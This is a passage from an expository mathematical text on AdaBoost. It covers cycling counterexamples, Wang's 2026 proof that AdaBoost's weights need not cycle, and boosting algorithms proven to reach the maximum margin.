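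The map multiplies all weights within a group by the same factors, so each group behaves like a single example with the group's total weight. The three groups therefore reproduce the three-example case. The edges tend to 0.618 as before, and the weights approach the following cycle.

| Stage | Examples 1 and 2, each | Examples 3 to 5, each | Examples 6 and 7, each | Example 8 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
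| I | 0.095 | 0.167 | 0.155 | 0 | 1 |
| II | 0.250 | 0.103 | 0.095 | 0 | 3 |
| III | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.250 | 0 | 2 |

At stage I, classifier 1 misclassifies examples with a total weight of 0.191, so its edge is 0.618. AdaBoost then divides the weights of examples 1 and 2 by 1 − 0.618, which gives 0.250 each, and the other weights by 1.618, which gives 0.103 and 0.095. These are the stage II weights. Rudin and colleagues proved that the cycle is stable, meaning that weights close enough to it move closer. They also proved that AdaBoost converges to it from equal starting weights.

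The normalised voting weights of classifiers 1, 2 and 3 therefore each tend to 1/3. In the limit, examples 1 to 7 have a margin of 1/3 and example 8 has a margin of 1. The minimum margin is 0.22 after three rounds, 0.28 after six and within 0.01 of 1/3 after 100, but it never approaches the maximum of 3/8. Even with an optimal weak learner in every round, AdaBoost achieves only eight ninths of the maximum margin. This is still well above the guaranteed margin, Υ(3/8), which is about 0.192.

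Which cycle AdaBoost enters depends on how it breaks ties. If it selects classifier 3 first and then classifier 1, which ties with classifier 4 in the second round, it goes through the same three classifiers in reverse order and again ends at 1/3. Other early choices can lead to cycles among other triples of classifiers. Rudin and colleagues also found starting values for the vote weights from which AdaBoost enters a cycle that attains 3/8, although finding such a cycle took some work. Whether AdaBoost reaches the maximum margin therefore depends on the starting weights as well as on the table M.

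### Why AdaBoost does not leave the cycle

A vote of three of these classifiers cannot reach a margin of 3/8. One of the three must have at least a third of the vote, and, like each of the eight classifiers, it is wrong on some example. The margin of that example is at most 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. AdaBoost therefore gets the best margin available from the three classifiers it uses, but reaching 3/8 requires more than three.

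The maximum margin requires all eight classifiers. With example weights (2, 3, 2, 1, 2, 2, 3, 1)/16, every classifier has an edge of 3/8, so the weighted average of the margins is 3/8 for every vote. A vote whose minimum margin is 3/8 must therefore give every example a margin of exactly 3/8. This condition gives eight linear equations, and their only solution is the vote above.

AdaBoost's vote gives example 8 a margin of 1 and the other examples only 1/3, so its weighted average margin is also (15/16)(1/3) + (1/16)(1) = 3/8. Its unweighted average margin is 5/12, which is higher than the maximum-margin vote's 3/8. As in the earlier comparison of votes A and B, raising the minimum margin lowers other margins.

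To see why the five unused classifiers stay unused, we can compute every edge at each stage of the cycle.

| Classifier | Stage I | Stage II | Stage III | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.618 | 0 | 0.382 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.382 | 0.618 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.382 | 0.618 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 4, 5 and 6, each | 0.476 | 0.294 | 0.564 | 0.444 |
| 7 | 0.500 | 0.309 | 0.191 | 0.333 |
| 8 | 0.358 | 0.603 | 0.373 | 0.444 |

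Classifiers 4, 5, 6 and 8 have an average edge of 4/9, compared with 1/3 for the three that AdaBoost uses. But AdaBoost selects the classifier with the largest edge under the current weights, and that is always one of the three. Selecting a classifier cuts its edge to zero. The next two updates raise it to 0.382 and then 0.618, and AdaBoost selects it again. Classifier 8 comes closest to being selected at stage II, where its edge is 0.015 below the largest.

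The average edges are the edges on the average of the three sets of example weights. If none of them exceeded 1/3, the min-max theorem would prove that 1/3 was the maximum margin. This happens in the three-example case, where the average edges of A, B and C are all 1/3. With eight examples, the larger averages allow a vote with a larger margin, but AdaBoost never uses these averages.

The size of AdaBoost's steps does not depend on the margin either. The vote weight α depends only on the current edge, so an edge of 0.618 always adds about 0.72 to the vote. In the long run, AdaBoost has the same edges and takes the same steps with three examples as with eight, and its minimum margin tends to 1/3 in both cases. This is the maximum with three examples, but the maximum with eight is 3/8, and no quantity in the update reflects the difference. To reach 3/8 with equal edges, AdaBoost would need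 edges of about 0.68.

The smooth margin G from the previous section also stalls. G rises in a round only if Υ(rₜ) exceeds its current value. For r = (√5 − 1)/2, we have 1 − r² = r and (1 + r)/(1 − r) = 1/r³, so Υ(r) = −ln r/(−3 ln r) = 1/3. The increase in G per round therefore shrinks to zero as G approaches 1/3.

When a cycle has unequal edges, the round with the smallest edge lowers G on every lap. This is because, in the long run, G is a weighted average of the values Υ(rₜ) over the cycle, and the smallest of these values must lie below the average. Rudin and colleagues proved in 2007 that if AdaBoost converges to a cycle, either G falls infinitely often or all edges in the cycle are equal. The edges are equal in the eight-example case, yet AdaBoost still misses the maximum margin, so avoiding decreases in G does not ensure the maximum margin either.

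According to Rätsch and Warmuth, Breiman conjectured in 1999 that AdaBoost fails to maximise the margin because its normalised vote weights may "circulate endlessly". In the eight-example case, however, the normalised vote weights converge to one third for each of three classifiers, and only the example weights keep circulating.

Shifting weight between examples in the same group, such as examples 3, 4 and 5, produces a different cycle with the same edges, so there is a continuum of cycles. AdaBoost moves the weights towards this continuum, but not back to any particular cycle on it. The counterexample still depends on the starting weights. At stage II, classifier 8 is wrong on examples 5 and 6, whose combined weight is 0.198. If the starting weights had been uneven enough to bring this sum below 0.191, AdaBoost would have selected classifier 8 and left the cycle.

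One counterexample also cannot show how often AdaBoost falls short. Rudin and colleagues suspected that bad cycles are more common than one would expect, even in realistic settings. A large problem often reduces to a small table if we remove the examples whose weights go to zero and the classifiers that AdaBoost stops using. However, optimal AdaBoost came close to the maximum in the earlier random experiments, and the shortfall here is only 1/24.

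### A weak learner that does not choose the largest edge

The example that settled Rätsch and Warmuth's conjecture is smaller.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Example 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Example 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Example 4 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

An equal vote of classifiers 1 to 4 gives every example a margin of 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. When the examples are weighted equally, those four classifiers each have an edge of 1/2 and classifier 5 has an edge of 0, so ρ = 1/2. Classifier 5 is never needed, because it makes all the mistakes of both classifier 1 and classifier 2. Optimal AdaBoost cycles through the first four classifiers and reaches a margin of 1/2.

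Now suppose the weak learner may return any classifier with an edge of at least 1/2. Starting from equal weights, it can cycle through classifiers 3, 4 and 5 in that order. The edges in successive rounds are then 0.5, 0.667, 0.6, 0.625, 0.615 and so on, never below 1/2. In the third round, for example, it returns classifier 5, which has an edge of 0.6, even though classifiers 1 and 2 have edges of 0.8.

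Examples 1 and 2 now behave like a single example, since classifiers 3, 4 and 5 treat them alike. The weights again approach the three-example cycle, and the minimum margin tends to 1/3 instead of 1/2. In that cycle, the weak learner chooses optimally when it returns classifier 3, whose edge of 0.618 is the largest available. Its other two choices are not optimal, because classifiers 1 and 2 have larger edges, 0.691 when it returns classifier 4 and 0.809 when it returns classifier 5.

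The 620-example construction in the previous section pushed the margin almost down to its guaranteed value, Υ(1/2) = 0.262, but it needed a huge set of base classifiers. Here, AdaBoost falls a third short of the maximum margin with only five. Testing AdaBoost with an optimal weak learner can also be misleading, because on this same table it reaches the maximum margin with an optimal weak learner but not with a non-optimal one.

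Choosing a classifier without the largest edge does not always reduce the margin. In the three-example case, an adequate weak learner can repeatedly return B, A, C, A, with edges of 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 for B and C and √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414 for A. A never has the largest edge available when it is chosen, but its edge exceeds the required 1/3. A is chosen twice as often as B or C and gets half as much vote weight each time, so each one's share of the vote again tends to one third. Rudin and colleagues observed that AdaBoost still attains the maximum margin in this case.

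### Support vectors in a cycle

In each of these cycles, all examples that keep a positive weight end up with the same margin. Rudin and colleagues proved that this happens whenever AdaBoost converges to a stable cycle. The examples that keep a positive weight are exactly the support vectors, which all have the minimum margin, and every example whose weight tends to zero has a larger margin.

The proof rests on the cycle condition. For a ±1 entry Mᵢⱼ and an edge r, the contribution of one round to the unnormalised margin of example i is

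Mᵢⱼα = ln(1 + Mᵢⱼr) − ½ ln(1 − r²).

One can check this by setting Mᵢⱼ to +1 and then to −1. We now add up the contributions over one lap. For an example of positive weight, the product of the factors 1 + Mᵢⱼr is 1, so the first logarithms sum to zero. What remains depends only on the edges and is the same for all such examples. Dividing by the total vote weight of one lap gives their common margin:

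−[ln(1 − r₁²) + … + ln(1 − r_T²)] / [ln((1 + r₁)/(1 − r₁)) + … + ln((1 + r_T)/(1 − r_T))].

For an example whose weight tends to zero, the product exceeds 1, so the first logarithms add a positive amount and the margin is larger. The cycle B, A, C, A tests the formula well because its edges differ. Its numerator is about 1.763 and its denominator about 5.288, so the formula again gives 1/3.

If all edges in a cycle have the same value r, the selected classifiers misclassify every support vector equally often, as Rudin and colleagues noted in 2007. A support vector classified correctly in k of the cycle's T rounds must satisfy (1 + r)^k (1 − r)^(T−k) = 1, which can hold for only one value of k. In the eight-example case, examples 1 to 7 are each misclassified exactly once per cycle.

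A shared margin need not be the maximum margin. To find out when it is, Rudin and colleagues formed a smaller table from M, keeping only the rows of the support vectors and the columns of the classifiers that appear in the cycle. They proved that AdaBoost reaches ρ if three conditions hold:

1. The maximum margin of the smaller table is also ρ.
2. Some vote of the classifiers in the cycle gives every support vector a margin of exactly ρ.
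3. The smaller table, as a matrix, is invertible.

AdaBoost's limiting vote gives all support vectors the same margin, and the vote in condition 2 gives them all the margin ρ. Because the matrix is invertible, only one vote, up to scaling, can give every row the same value. The weights in each vote sum to 1, so the two votes are identical and AdaBoost's margin is ρ.

The first two conditions are also necessary, and AdaBoost misses the maximum margin in both counterexamples because they violate condition 1. With eight examples, the smaller table contains only classifiers 1, 2 and 3, and its maximum margin is 1/3 instead of 3/8. With four examples and a merely adequate weak learner, it contains classifiers 3, 4 and 5, and its maximum margin is 1/3 instead of 1/2.

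Condition 3 is sufficient but not necessary. If we add a copy of one example to the three-example case, the smaller table has four rows and three columns, so it cannot be invertible. AdaBoost still reaches 1/3, because the two copies act as one example.

These conditions apply only once AdaBoost has settled into a cycle. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) proves, with a computer-assisted counterexample, that it does not always do so. *On the Convergence Properties of Optimal AdaBoost* (2012) shows that under certain conditions the margins converge even without a cycle, though not necessarily to the maximum.

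## Whether AdaBoost's example weights always settle into a cycle

In the three-example and eight-example cases, the example weights approach a cycle, and the limiting margin can be calculated exactly from the edges in that cycle. Before Rudin and colleagues found these cycles in 2004, theorems gave only lower bounds on the margin. If the weights always approached a cycle, studying cycles would be enough to settle every question about AdaBoost's limiting margin.

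The question arises only when the maximum margin ρ is positive, because the weights converge to a single set of values when ρ = 0.

In early experiments, Rudin and colleagues ran optimal AdaBoost on random tables of +1s and −1s. They almost always found cycles when the tables were small, and found some even in tables with hundreds of rows or columns. In one case, however, they saw signs of chaos. The run was sensitive to its starting weights and moved into and out of cyclic behaviour. A finite run cannot show whether the weights eventually settle into a cycle, because they may start or stop cycling after the run ends.

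In *Open Problem* (2012), Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies asked whether the weights always converge to a cycle. Converging to a cycle means that, for some period h, the weights in rounds h, 2h, 3h and so on approach one fixed set of values, those in rounds h + 1, 2h + 1, 3h + 1 and so on approach another, and likewise for the rest of the period. The weights may never repeat exactly. *Limit Cycles of AdaBoost* (2022) links such cycles to continued fractions. The three-example case hints at why. Each edge there is 1/(1 + the previous edge), so the edges converge to 1/(1 + 1/(1 + 1/(1 + …))), which is about 0.618.

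### Cycles, convergent margins and maximum margins

Three claims about AdaBoost's long-run behaviour are easy to confuse: that the example weights approach a cycle, that the minimum margin converges, and that its limit is ρ.

The first claim implies the second, because if the weights approach a cycle, so do the edges, which determine the limiting minimum margin. The first claim does not imply the third, as the eight-example case shows.

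The second claim does not obviously require the first. Margins depend on each base classifier's share of the total vote, and these shares can converge even if the order in which AdaBoost selects the classifiers never becomes periodic. Similarly, the share of heads in a long series of coin tosses approaches a fixed value without the tosses falling into a repeating pattern.

### Averages that converge without a cycle

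Joshua Belanich and Luis Ortiz developed this idea in *On the Convergence Properties of Optimal AdaBoost*. Their main condition is that ties between base classifiers eventually disappear. More precisely, the weights that AdaBoost can still reach after arbitrarily many rounds must lie in a closed set where no two base classifiers tie for the largest edge, unless the two differ only on examples of weight zero.

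A tiny change in the weights near a tie can change which classifier AdaBoost selects and so make the next weights jump. Away from ties, the update is continuous. A theorem of Krylov and Bogolyubov then guarantees that the update leaves some probability distribution over sets of weights unchanged. Given such a distribution, Birkhoff's ergodic theorem implies that almost any function of the weights, averaged over rounds, converges.

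One such function is the vote weight that a given base classifier receives in a round, which is zero if AdaBoost does not select it. When these averages converge, so do the classifiers' shares of the vote, and hence the margins. The predicted label for a new object also converges, unless the limiting vote is exactly tied. If such ties have probability zero, the generalisation error converges too. These results do not show that the limiting margin is the maximum, which Belanich and Ortiz did not set out to prove.

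The theorem holds for "almost all" starting weights, but in the 2015 version of the paper this phrase leaves out a lot, because it excludes any start from which AdaBoost approaches its long-run set of weights without ever entering it. In the three-example case, when the weights start equal, every later weight is rational, but the weights in the cycle are irrational, so AdaBoost never enters the cycle. The averages plainly converge in this case, but the theorem does not prove it.

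In tests on real datasets, Belanich and Ortiz found no violation of the condition that ties disappear, but they did not prove that it holds. They also looked for cycles by boosting decision stumps for up to 100,000 rounds. The number of different stumps AdaBoost had selected kept growing roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. At that pace, AdaBoost would need between 10²² and 10⁵⁸ rounds, depending on the dataset, to use every stump it could ever select. In 2015 they took this as evidence against cycling. The growth suggests that these runs had not yet settled into a cycle, but it must eventually stop because the number of stumps is finite.

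By 2023 Belanich and Ortiz had changed their minds. They proved that certain arbitrarily accurate approximations of AdaBoost cycle, and argued that AdaBoost itself probably always does, though its cycles are hard to detect. An approximation can cycle even if the exact algorithm does not. For example, rounding the weights to a fixed number of digits and breaking ties by a fixed rule leaves only finitely many possible sets of weights, so the run must eventually repeat.

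### Two small problems with the same cycle

In 2026 Erik Wang showed that exact AdaBoost does not always cycle. The counterexample in *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* has 2,500 training examples, eight base classifiers and a maximum margin of 1/5. Optimal AdaBoost never approaches a cycle on this example when it starts from equal weights, however it breaks ties.

The construction begins with two small problems, A and B. Problem A consists of the first four rows of the table below, and problem B consists of all five.

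| Example | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 | Classifier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 5 (B only) | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

A vote with weights (2, 1, 1, 1)/5 gives examples 1 to 4 a margin of 1/5 and example 5 a margin of 3/5. Example weights of (1, 2, 1, 1)/5 on examples 1 to 4 and zero on example 5 give every classifier an edge of 1/5. The maximum margin is therefore 1/5 in both problems.

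Problem A has a cycle of ten rounds. The table below follows the first five, with the weights as they stand before each selection.

| Selected | Edge | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.274 | 0.137 | 0.363 | 0.242 | 0.258 |
| 3 | 0.405 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.190 | 0.202 |
| 4 | 0.350 | 0.181 | 0.356 | 0.319 | 0.144 |
| 1 | 0.473 | 0.278 | 0.264 | 0.236 | 0.222 |
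| 2 | 0.378 | 0.189 | 0.500 | 0.161 | 0.151 |
| (after five rounds) | | 0.137 | 0.363 | 0.258 | 0.242 |

After five rounds the weights are back where they started, except that examples 3 and 4 have swapped theirs. In the next five rounds, classifiers 3 and 4 also swap places, and the original weights return. Erik Wang calls each run of five updates a burst.

Problem B has the same cycle, with zero weight on example 5. If that example starts with a positive weight, the weight fades. Only classifier 2 misclassifies example 5, so near the cycle each burst multiplies its weight by 1/(1.274 × 1.405 × 1.350 × 1.473 × 0.622), or about 0.452. This weight is the slowest-fading deviation from the cycle in problem B. In problem A, which has no fifth example, each burst multiplies the slowest-fading deviation by 0.307.

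### Running both problems at once

The two problems are then combined into one. Each example in the combined problem pairs one example from A with one from B, giving 4 × 5 = 20 examples. Of the eight base classifiers, four depend only on the first member of the pair and behave like the classifiers of A, and the other four depend only on the second member and behave like those of B.

Suppose the starting weight of each pair is the product of a weight from A and a weight from B. When AdaBoost selects one of A's classifiers, it divides each pair's weight by a number that depends only on the pair's first member. This changes A's weights exactly as AdaBoost would on A alone, and leaves B's weights unchanged. The combined run is therefore two separate runs of AdaBoost, and in each round only the one with the larger available edge advances.

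Near the cycle, each burst begins with classifier 1, which is wrong only on example 2. Let the weight of example 2 be 0.363 − x, where 0.363 is its value in the cycle. Classifier 1 then has edge 0.274 + 2x, so AdaBoost starts each burst on the problem with the larger x, which is the one further from the cycle. The remaining edges in the burst are all about 0.35 or more, while the largest edge in the other problem is still only about 0.274, so AdaBoost completes all five updates before it can switch.

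A burst multiplies x by about 0.307 in problem A and by about 0.452 in problem B. The next table applies these factors to the values the actual run reaches after 140 rounds.

| Burst after round 140 | x in A (units of 10⁻⁸) | x in B (units of 10⁻⁸) | Problem updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.138 | 1.317 | A |
| 2 | 0.657 | 1.317 | B |
| 3 | 0.657 | 0.594 | A |
| 4 | 0.202 | 0.594 | B |
| 5 | 0.202 | 0.268 | B |
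| 6 | 0.202 | 0.121 | A |

After some point, AdaBoost never updates A in two bursts in a row, and never updates B in more than two bursts in a row. However, the order of single and double B bursts does not become periodic.

### Why the order never becomes periodic

Since AdaBoost always shrinks the larger x, the ratio between the two stays within fixed limits. After a bursts of A and b bursts of B, the two values are roughly proportional to 0.307ᵃ and 0.452ᵇ. For these to stay comparable, a ln 0.307 and b ln 0.452 can differ only by a bounded amount. It follows that the share of bursts that go to A tends to

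ln 0.452 / (ln 0.307 + ln 0.452) ≈ 0.4026.

A periodic order would make this share a fraction of two whole numbers, such as 2/5. Erik Wang proved that the share is irrational.

Let c and c′ be the exact factors in A and B. If the share were rational, some positive whole-number power of c would equal some positive whole-number power of c′. Each factor is a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients that does not split into simpler ones. This polynomial has degree 14 for c and degree 7 for c′, and the product of all its roots, called the norm, is 1/2 for c and 1 for c′. Taking norms of the two equal powers would therefore make some positive power of 1/2 equal to 1, which is impossible.

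The example weights themselves cannot approach a cycle. At the boundaries between bursts, the total weight of the pairs that contain A's example 4 is close to either 0.258 or 0.242. This total switches from one value to the other when AdaBoost updates A and stays near the same value when AdaBoost updates B. If the weights approached a cycle, these switches, and therefore the bursts of A, would eventually occur in a periodic order.

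### Equal starting weights and exact arithmetic

The run starts from weights of (7, 18, 12, 13)/50 in A and (8, 17, 11, 13, 1)/50 in B, so each pair's weight is a multiple of 1/2,500. To get equal starting weights, Erik Wang replaced each pair with identical copies, one for each 1/2,500 of its weight. The pair of first examples, with weight 56/2,500, became 56 examples. AdaBoost treats identical examples as one, so the copies' combined weight follows the same path as the original pair's weight.

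A computer program followed the first 140 rounds and checked the other finite calculations in the proof, including how fast deviations shrink near the cycle. It used exact fractions and intervals guaranteed to contain the true values, so rounding errors could not affect the result. A second implementation reproduced the main inequalities, but it was written from the same specification and shared some code with the first. A written proof extends these checks to infinitely many rounds.

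A simulation in standard computer arithmetic would not have been enough. The difference between the best edges of A and B shrinks with every few bursts, and by about round 350 it is smaller than 10⁻¹⁶, roughly the precision of that arithmetic. From then on, rounding errors would determine which problem AdaBoost updates.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed combining two systems whose rates have an irrational ratio, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro then devised the construction. Wang chose which directions to pursue and checked the proof. Later models helped reduce the number of examples from 10³⁰ to 2,500.

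On the 20 pairs, AdaBoost also fails to cycle from every nearby set of starting weights that are still products. The proof does not cover nearby starting weights without this product form, and it does not estimate how often AdaBoost fails to cycle on ordinary data. AdaBoost may still usually cycle on small random tables, as the 2004 experiments suggested.

### The margin in the counterexample

Wang's theorem covers only the example weights, but the limiting margins follow from the cycle the two problems share. With the edges in the table above, classifier 1 gains a vote weight of 0.281 + 0.514 = 0.795 per burst and classifier 2 gains 0.398. Classifiers 3 and 4 alternate between gaining 0.430 and 0.366, so each averages 0.398. In each problem, the vote weights therefore approach the proportions 2 : 1 : 1 : 1, which give the maximum margin of 1/5.

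In the limit, every burst adds the same total vote weight, so A's classifiers end up with about 40.3% of the vote and B's with 59.7%. Of the 2,500 examples, 2,450 have a limiting margin of 1/5, and the other 50, which contain B's example 5, have one of about 0.44. So AdaBoost reaches the maximum margin here without ever approaching a cycle, unlike in the eight-example case, where it approaches a cycle and falls short of the maximum.

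Belanich and Ortiz's theorem does not cover this run, because the best edges of A and B tie in the limit. The margins still converge, so the absence of ties is sufficient for their conclusion but not necessary. Neither result proves that AdaBoost's margins converge on every training set.

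## Algorithms that do reach the maximum margin

AdaBoost sets each vote weight using only the current edge, not the current minimum margin. Most algorithms proven to reach ρ choose base classifiers and update example weights as AdaBoost does, and differ only in taking shorter steps. Linear programming instead recalculates all the vote weights in every round.

### Where a step stops

Let a(u) = ½ ln((1 + u)/(1 − u)). AdaBoost gives a classifier with edge r the vote weight a(r). This reduces the classifier's edge on the new example weights to 0. A smaller vote weight of a(r) − a(u) reduces the edge to u instead. The following algorithms differ only in u.

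| Algorithm | Edge u at which the step stops |
|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 0 |
| AdaBoost with a fixed target | a target margin θ, set in advance |
| arc-gv | the minimum margin before the step |
| AdaBoost* | the smallest edge found so far, minus a constant ν |
| Coordinate ascent boosting | the smooth margin G after the step |
| Approximate coordinate ascent boosting | the smooth margin G before the step |

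The earlier bound on the fraction of training examples with margin at most θ explains the reason for stopping early. Each round multiplies that bound by exp(θα)Z, where α is the vote weight and Z is the sum that normalises the example weights. AdaBoost chooses α to minimise this factor for θ = 0, which is best for reducing training error. For any other θ, the best choice is α = a(r) − a(θ), which makes the factor at most exp(−(r − θ)²/2).

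### Arc-gv

Breiman's arc-gv replaces the target with the current minimum margin μ, so its vote weight is a(r) − a(μ). Suppose AdaBoost has run for a long time on the eight-example case, where the selected classifier has edge 0.618 and μ is 1/3. AdaBoost's next step is a(0.618) = 0.722, while arc-gv's would be 0.722 − a(1/3) = 0.722 − 0.347 = 0.375.

Arc-gv's shorter steps are enough to break the cycle. If arc-gv takes over at stage I, it first selects classifiers 1 and 3, as AdaBoost would. AdaBoost would then select classifier 2, but after the shorter steps its edge is only 0.263, while classifiers 4, 5 and 6 have edges of about 0.456. Arc-gv therefore selects one of these three, which are needed for the maximum-margin vote but which AdaBoost never uses.

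Reyzin and Schapire note that arc-gv's minimum margin converges to ρ if the edges are large enough, as they are when the weak learner always returns the classifier with the largest edge. Ron Meir and Gunnar Rätsch had a simple proof only for a variant that replaces μ with the largest minimum margin reached so far, and their proof gave no convergence rate.

Rudin and colleagues found a rate for Breiman's original version in 2007, assuming only that every edge is at least ρ. Let s be the total vote weight when the smooth margin G first becomes positive. Within another

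(s + ln 2) / ε^((3−ρ)/(1−ρ))

rounds, arc-gv's minimum margin has come within ε of ρ at least once. The minimum margin can fall in some rounds, but from then on G rises in every round.

The bound is very weak for large ρ. At ρ = 0.5, the exponent is 5. With 1,000 examples, ε = 0.05 and early edges of 0.5, the bound allows about 88 million rounds.

### AdaBoost*

Rätsch and Warmuth's AdaBoost*, which some papers call AdaBoostV, has a much better guarantee. It uses the smallest edge found so far as its estimate of ρ. If every edge is at least ρ, this estimate is too, and it never increases as the run continues. AdaBoost* stops each step ν below this estimate.

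The proof is short. Every stopping edge u is at least ρ − ν, and every edge r exceeds the stopping edge by at least ν. The bound on the fraction of examples with margin at most ρ − ν therefore shrinks by a factor of at least exp(ν²/2) each round. After slightly more than 2 ln(n)/ν² rounds, this bound is below 1/n, so every training example has a margin above ρ − ν. Rudin and colleagues give 2 log₂(n)/ν² rounds, which is about 1.4 times as many. For 1,000 examples and ν = 0.05, the two formulas give about 5,500 and 8,000 rounds.

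The user must choose ν before the run. For any fixed ν, the margin generally does not converge to ρ, and if ν is too large, the margin may stay further below ρ than desired. If ν is too small, the run takes very long, because halving ν quadruples the number of rounds. Rudin and colleagues report that in one of their earlier experiments, a slightly too small ν kept the algorithm from converging in a reasonable time.

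### Coordinate ascent on the smooth margin

Rudin and colleagues' two algorithms do not need this setting. Both start as AdaBoost and switch once G is positive, which takes at most 2 ln(n)/(−ln(1 − ρ²)) + 1 rounds. Coordinate ascent boosting then chooses the vote weight that maximises G. There is no formula for this weight, so the algorithm searches for it numerically in each round. The approximate version uses the value of G before the step, which gives an explicit formula and a slightly longer step. Both increase G in every round, and their minimum margins converge to ρ if every edge is at least ρ.

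Their explicit bound on the number of rounds is the same as arc-gv's. In the long run, the number of rounds grows more slowly than this bound, at most in proportion to 1/ε^(3+δ) for any δ > 0, but the theorem does not specify the constant, which depends on the table M. The exponent 3 cannot be lowered in the worst case, where every edge equals ρ.

A rough calculation shows where the 3 comes from. Let e = ρ − G be the remaining shortfall and s the total vote weight. When e is small, each step is proportional to e and raises G by about the step times e/(2s), so the shortfall shrinks like 1/√s. Because s grows each round by an amount proportional to e, it grows only like t^(2/3) over t rounds, and e shrinks like 1/t^(1/3). AdaBoost* avoids this slowdown because its steps never shrink to zero, but for the same reason it may stay ν short of the maximum.

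In experiments, the coordinate ascent algorithms converged much faster than the bounds suggest, especially when the edges were large. The difference between the smallest edge so far and G can be used to decide when to stop. The smallest edge is at least ρ and G is always below ρ, so this difference is an upper bound on how far the current margin is below ρ.

### Small steps with the original loss

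All these algorithms use an estimate of the margin to shorten their steps. Making every step small also works. Saharon Rosset, Ji Zhu and Trevor Hastie studied this in 2004 with a version of boosting that adds the same tiny amount to one vote weight in each round. When that amount is very small, the combined vote stays close to the one with the lowest possible exponential loss for the same total weight s.

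The votes on this path approach the maximum margin. For a given total weight s, the vote with the lowest loss also has the highest smooth margin G. The maximum-margin vote has a G of at least ρ − (ln n)/s, and G is always below the minimum margin μ, so every vote on the path satisfies

μ ≥ ρ − (ln n)/s.

With 1,000 examples, a total weight of 691 brings the margin within 0.01 of the maximum. Shorter steps follow the path more closely than AdaBoost's full steps, which overshoot it.

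Telgarsky calculated how many rounds this takes for several kinds of step. The simplest gives a classifier with edge r the vote weight νr, for a constant ν between 0 and 1. After t rounds, the minimum margin is at least

ρ(1 − ν/2) − ln(n)/(tνρ),

once t is large enough for all the margins to be non-negative. It reaches ρ(1 − ν) within 2 ln(n)/(νρ)² rounds. For 1,000 examples, ρ = 0.5 and ν = 0.1, this guarantees a margin of 0.45 after about 5,500 rounds, as many as AdaBoost* needs for the same margin. The difference is that ν now sets the shortfall as a fraction of ρ. To come within a given distance ε of the maximum, one would have to set ν = ε/ρ, which requires knowing ρ.

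Multiplying AdaBoost's own steps by ν is the "shrinkage" that Jerome Friedman had proposed for gradient boosting, a family of methods that add trees one at a time to reduce a loss. The guaranteed margin approaches ρ as these steps shrink, but Telgarsky did not say how many rounds it takes to get close to ρ.

Actual runs can do better than this guarantee. In the eight-example case, half steps guarantee a margin of only 0.287, but in Telgarsky's test they reached the maximum, 3/8. Any multiplier below about 0.92 was enough to reach it.

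This threshold follows from the cycle. Suppose AdaBoost continues to select classifiers 1, 3 and 2 in turn, with all steps multiplied by ν. For the cycle to repeat, the total weights of the three groups of examples must be in the proportions 1 : p : p², where p³ = (p + p²)^ν. With full steps, p is the golden ratio, 1.618, and it falls as ν falls. When classifier 3's turn comes, it misclassifies the lightest group, which has weight 1. Classifier 8 misclassifies half of that group and a third of the middle group, a total weight of 1/2 + p/3, since the weight of example 8 has vanished. When p is below 1.5, this total is less than 1, so classifier 8 has the larger edge and the cycle breaks. Setting p = 1.5 gives ν = 3 ln 1.5/ln 3.75 = 0.920.

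Slightly shorter steps are enough to reach the maximum margin with the same loss, training set and rule for choosing classifiers, so AdaBoost's failure comes from its step size and not from the exponential loss. Telgarsky proved similar results for the logistic loss, which behaves like the exponential loss once the examples are well classified. These results do not extend to the hinge loss, which is zero once yF(x) passes a fixed level on every example. An algorithm that minimises the hinge loss can therefore stop at a vote with poor margins.

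### Linear programming

The maximum margin is the solution of a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the vote weights w and the minimum margin m:

maximise m, subject to Σⱼ Mᵢⱼwⱼ ≥ m for every example i, Σⱼ wⱼ = 1 and every wⱼ ≥ 0.

If the table M is small enough to write down, a standard solver finds the best vote directly. In LP-AdaBoost, Grove and Schuurmans ran AdaBoost and then recalculated the vote weights of the classifiers it had found. This gives the largest minimum margin those classifiers allow, but it cannot add classifiers that AdaBoost missed. In the eight-example case, if AdaBoost has found only classifiers 1, 2 and 3, LP-AdaBoost still ends with a minimum margin of 1/3.

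Column generation solves this problem by adding classifiers as needed:

1. Solve the linear program for the classifiers found so far. Let β be the best minimum margin.
2. Take the example weights from the dual program, which minimises the largest edge of those classifiers. By the min-max theorem, this largest edge is also β.
3. Ask the weak learner for a classifier with an edge above β on these example weights.
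4. If there is one, add it and return to step 1. If there is none, β equals ρ and the current vote is optimal.

In the eight-example case, if we start with classifiers 1, 2 and 3, β is 1/3 and the dual program gives each of the three groups a total weight of 1/3. If the weight is equal within each group, classifiers 4, 5, 6 and 8 each have an edge of 4/9, so the procedure adds one of them. Each classifier it adds has an edge above β, so it cannot be one the procedure already has. Since only a vote of all eight classifiers reaches 3/8, the procedure stops after five additions.

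The method reaches ρ exactly and in finitely many rounds, but only if the weak learner finds a suitable classifier whenever one exists. An ordinary tree-growing algorithm may miss one, and the method then stops too early. The method also has to solve a linear program in every round. *Boosting Revisited* (Akkerman, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that the number of rounds grows in proportion to n in the worst case.

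The example weights can also be erratic. In the case above, the dual program has other optimal solutions, such as a weight of 1/3 on each of examples 1, 3 and 6, which would make the weak learner ignore the other five. Later variants, such as TotalBoost and ERLPBoost, add an entropy term that favours spreading the weight over many examples. This keeps the number of rounds roughly proportional to the logarithm of n, though each round takes longer to compute.

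### Soft margins

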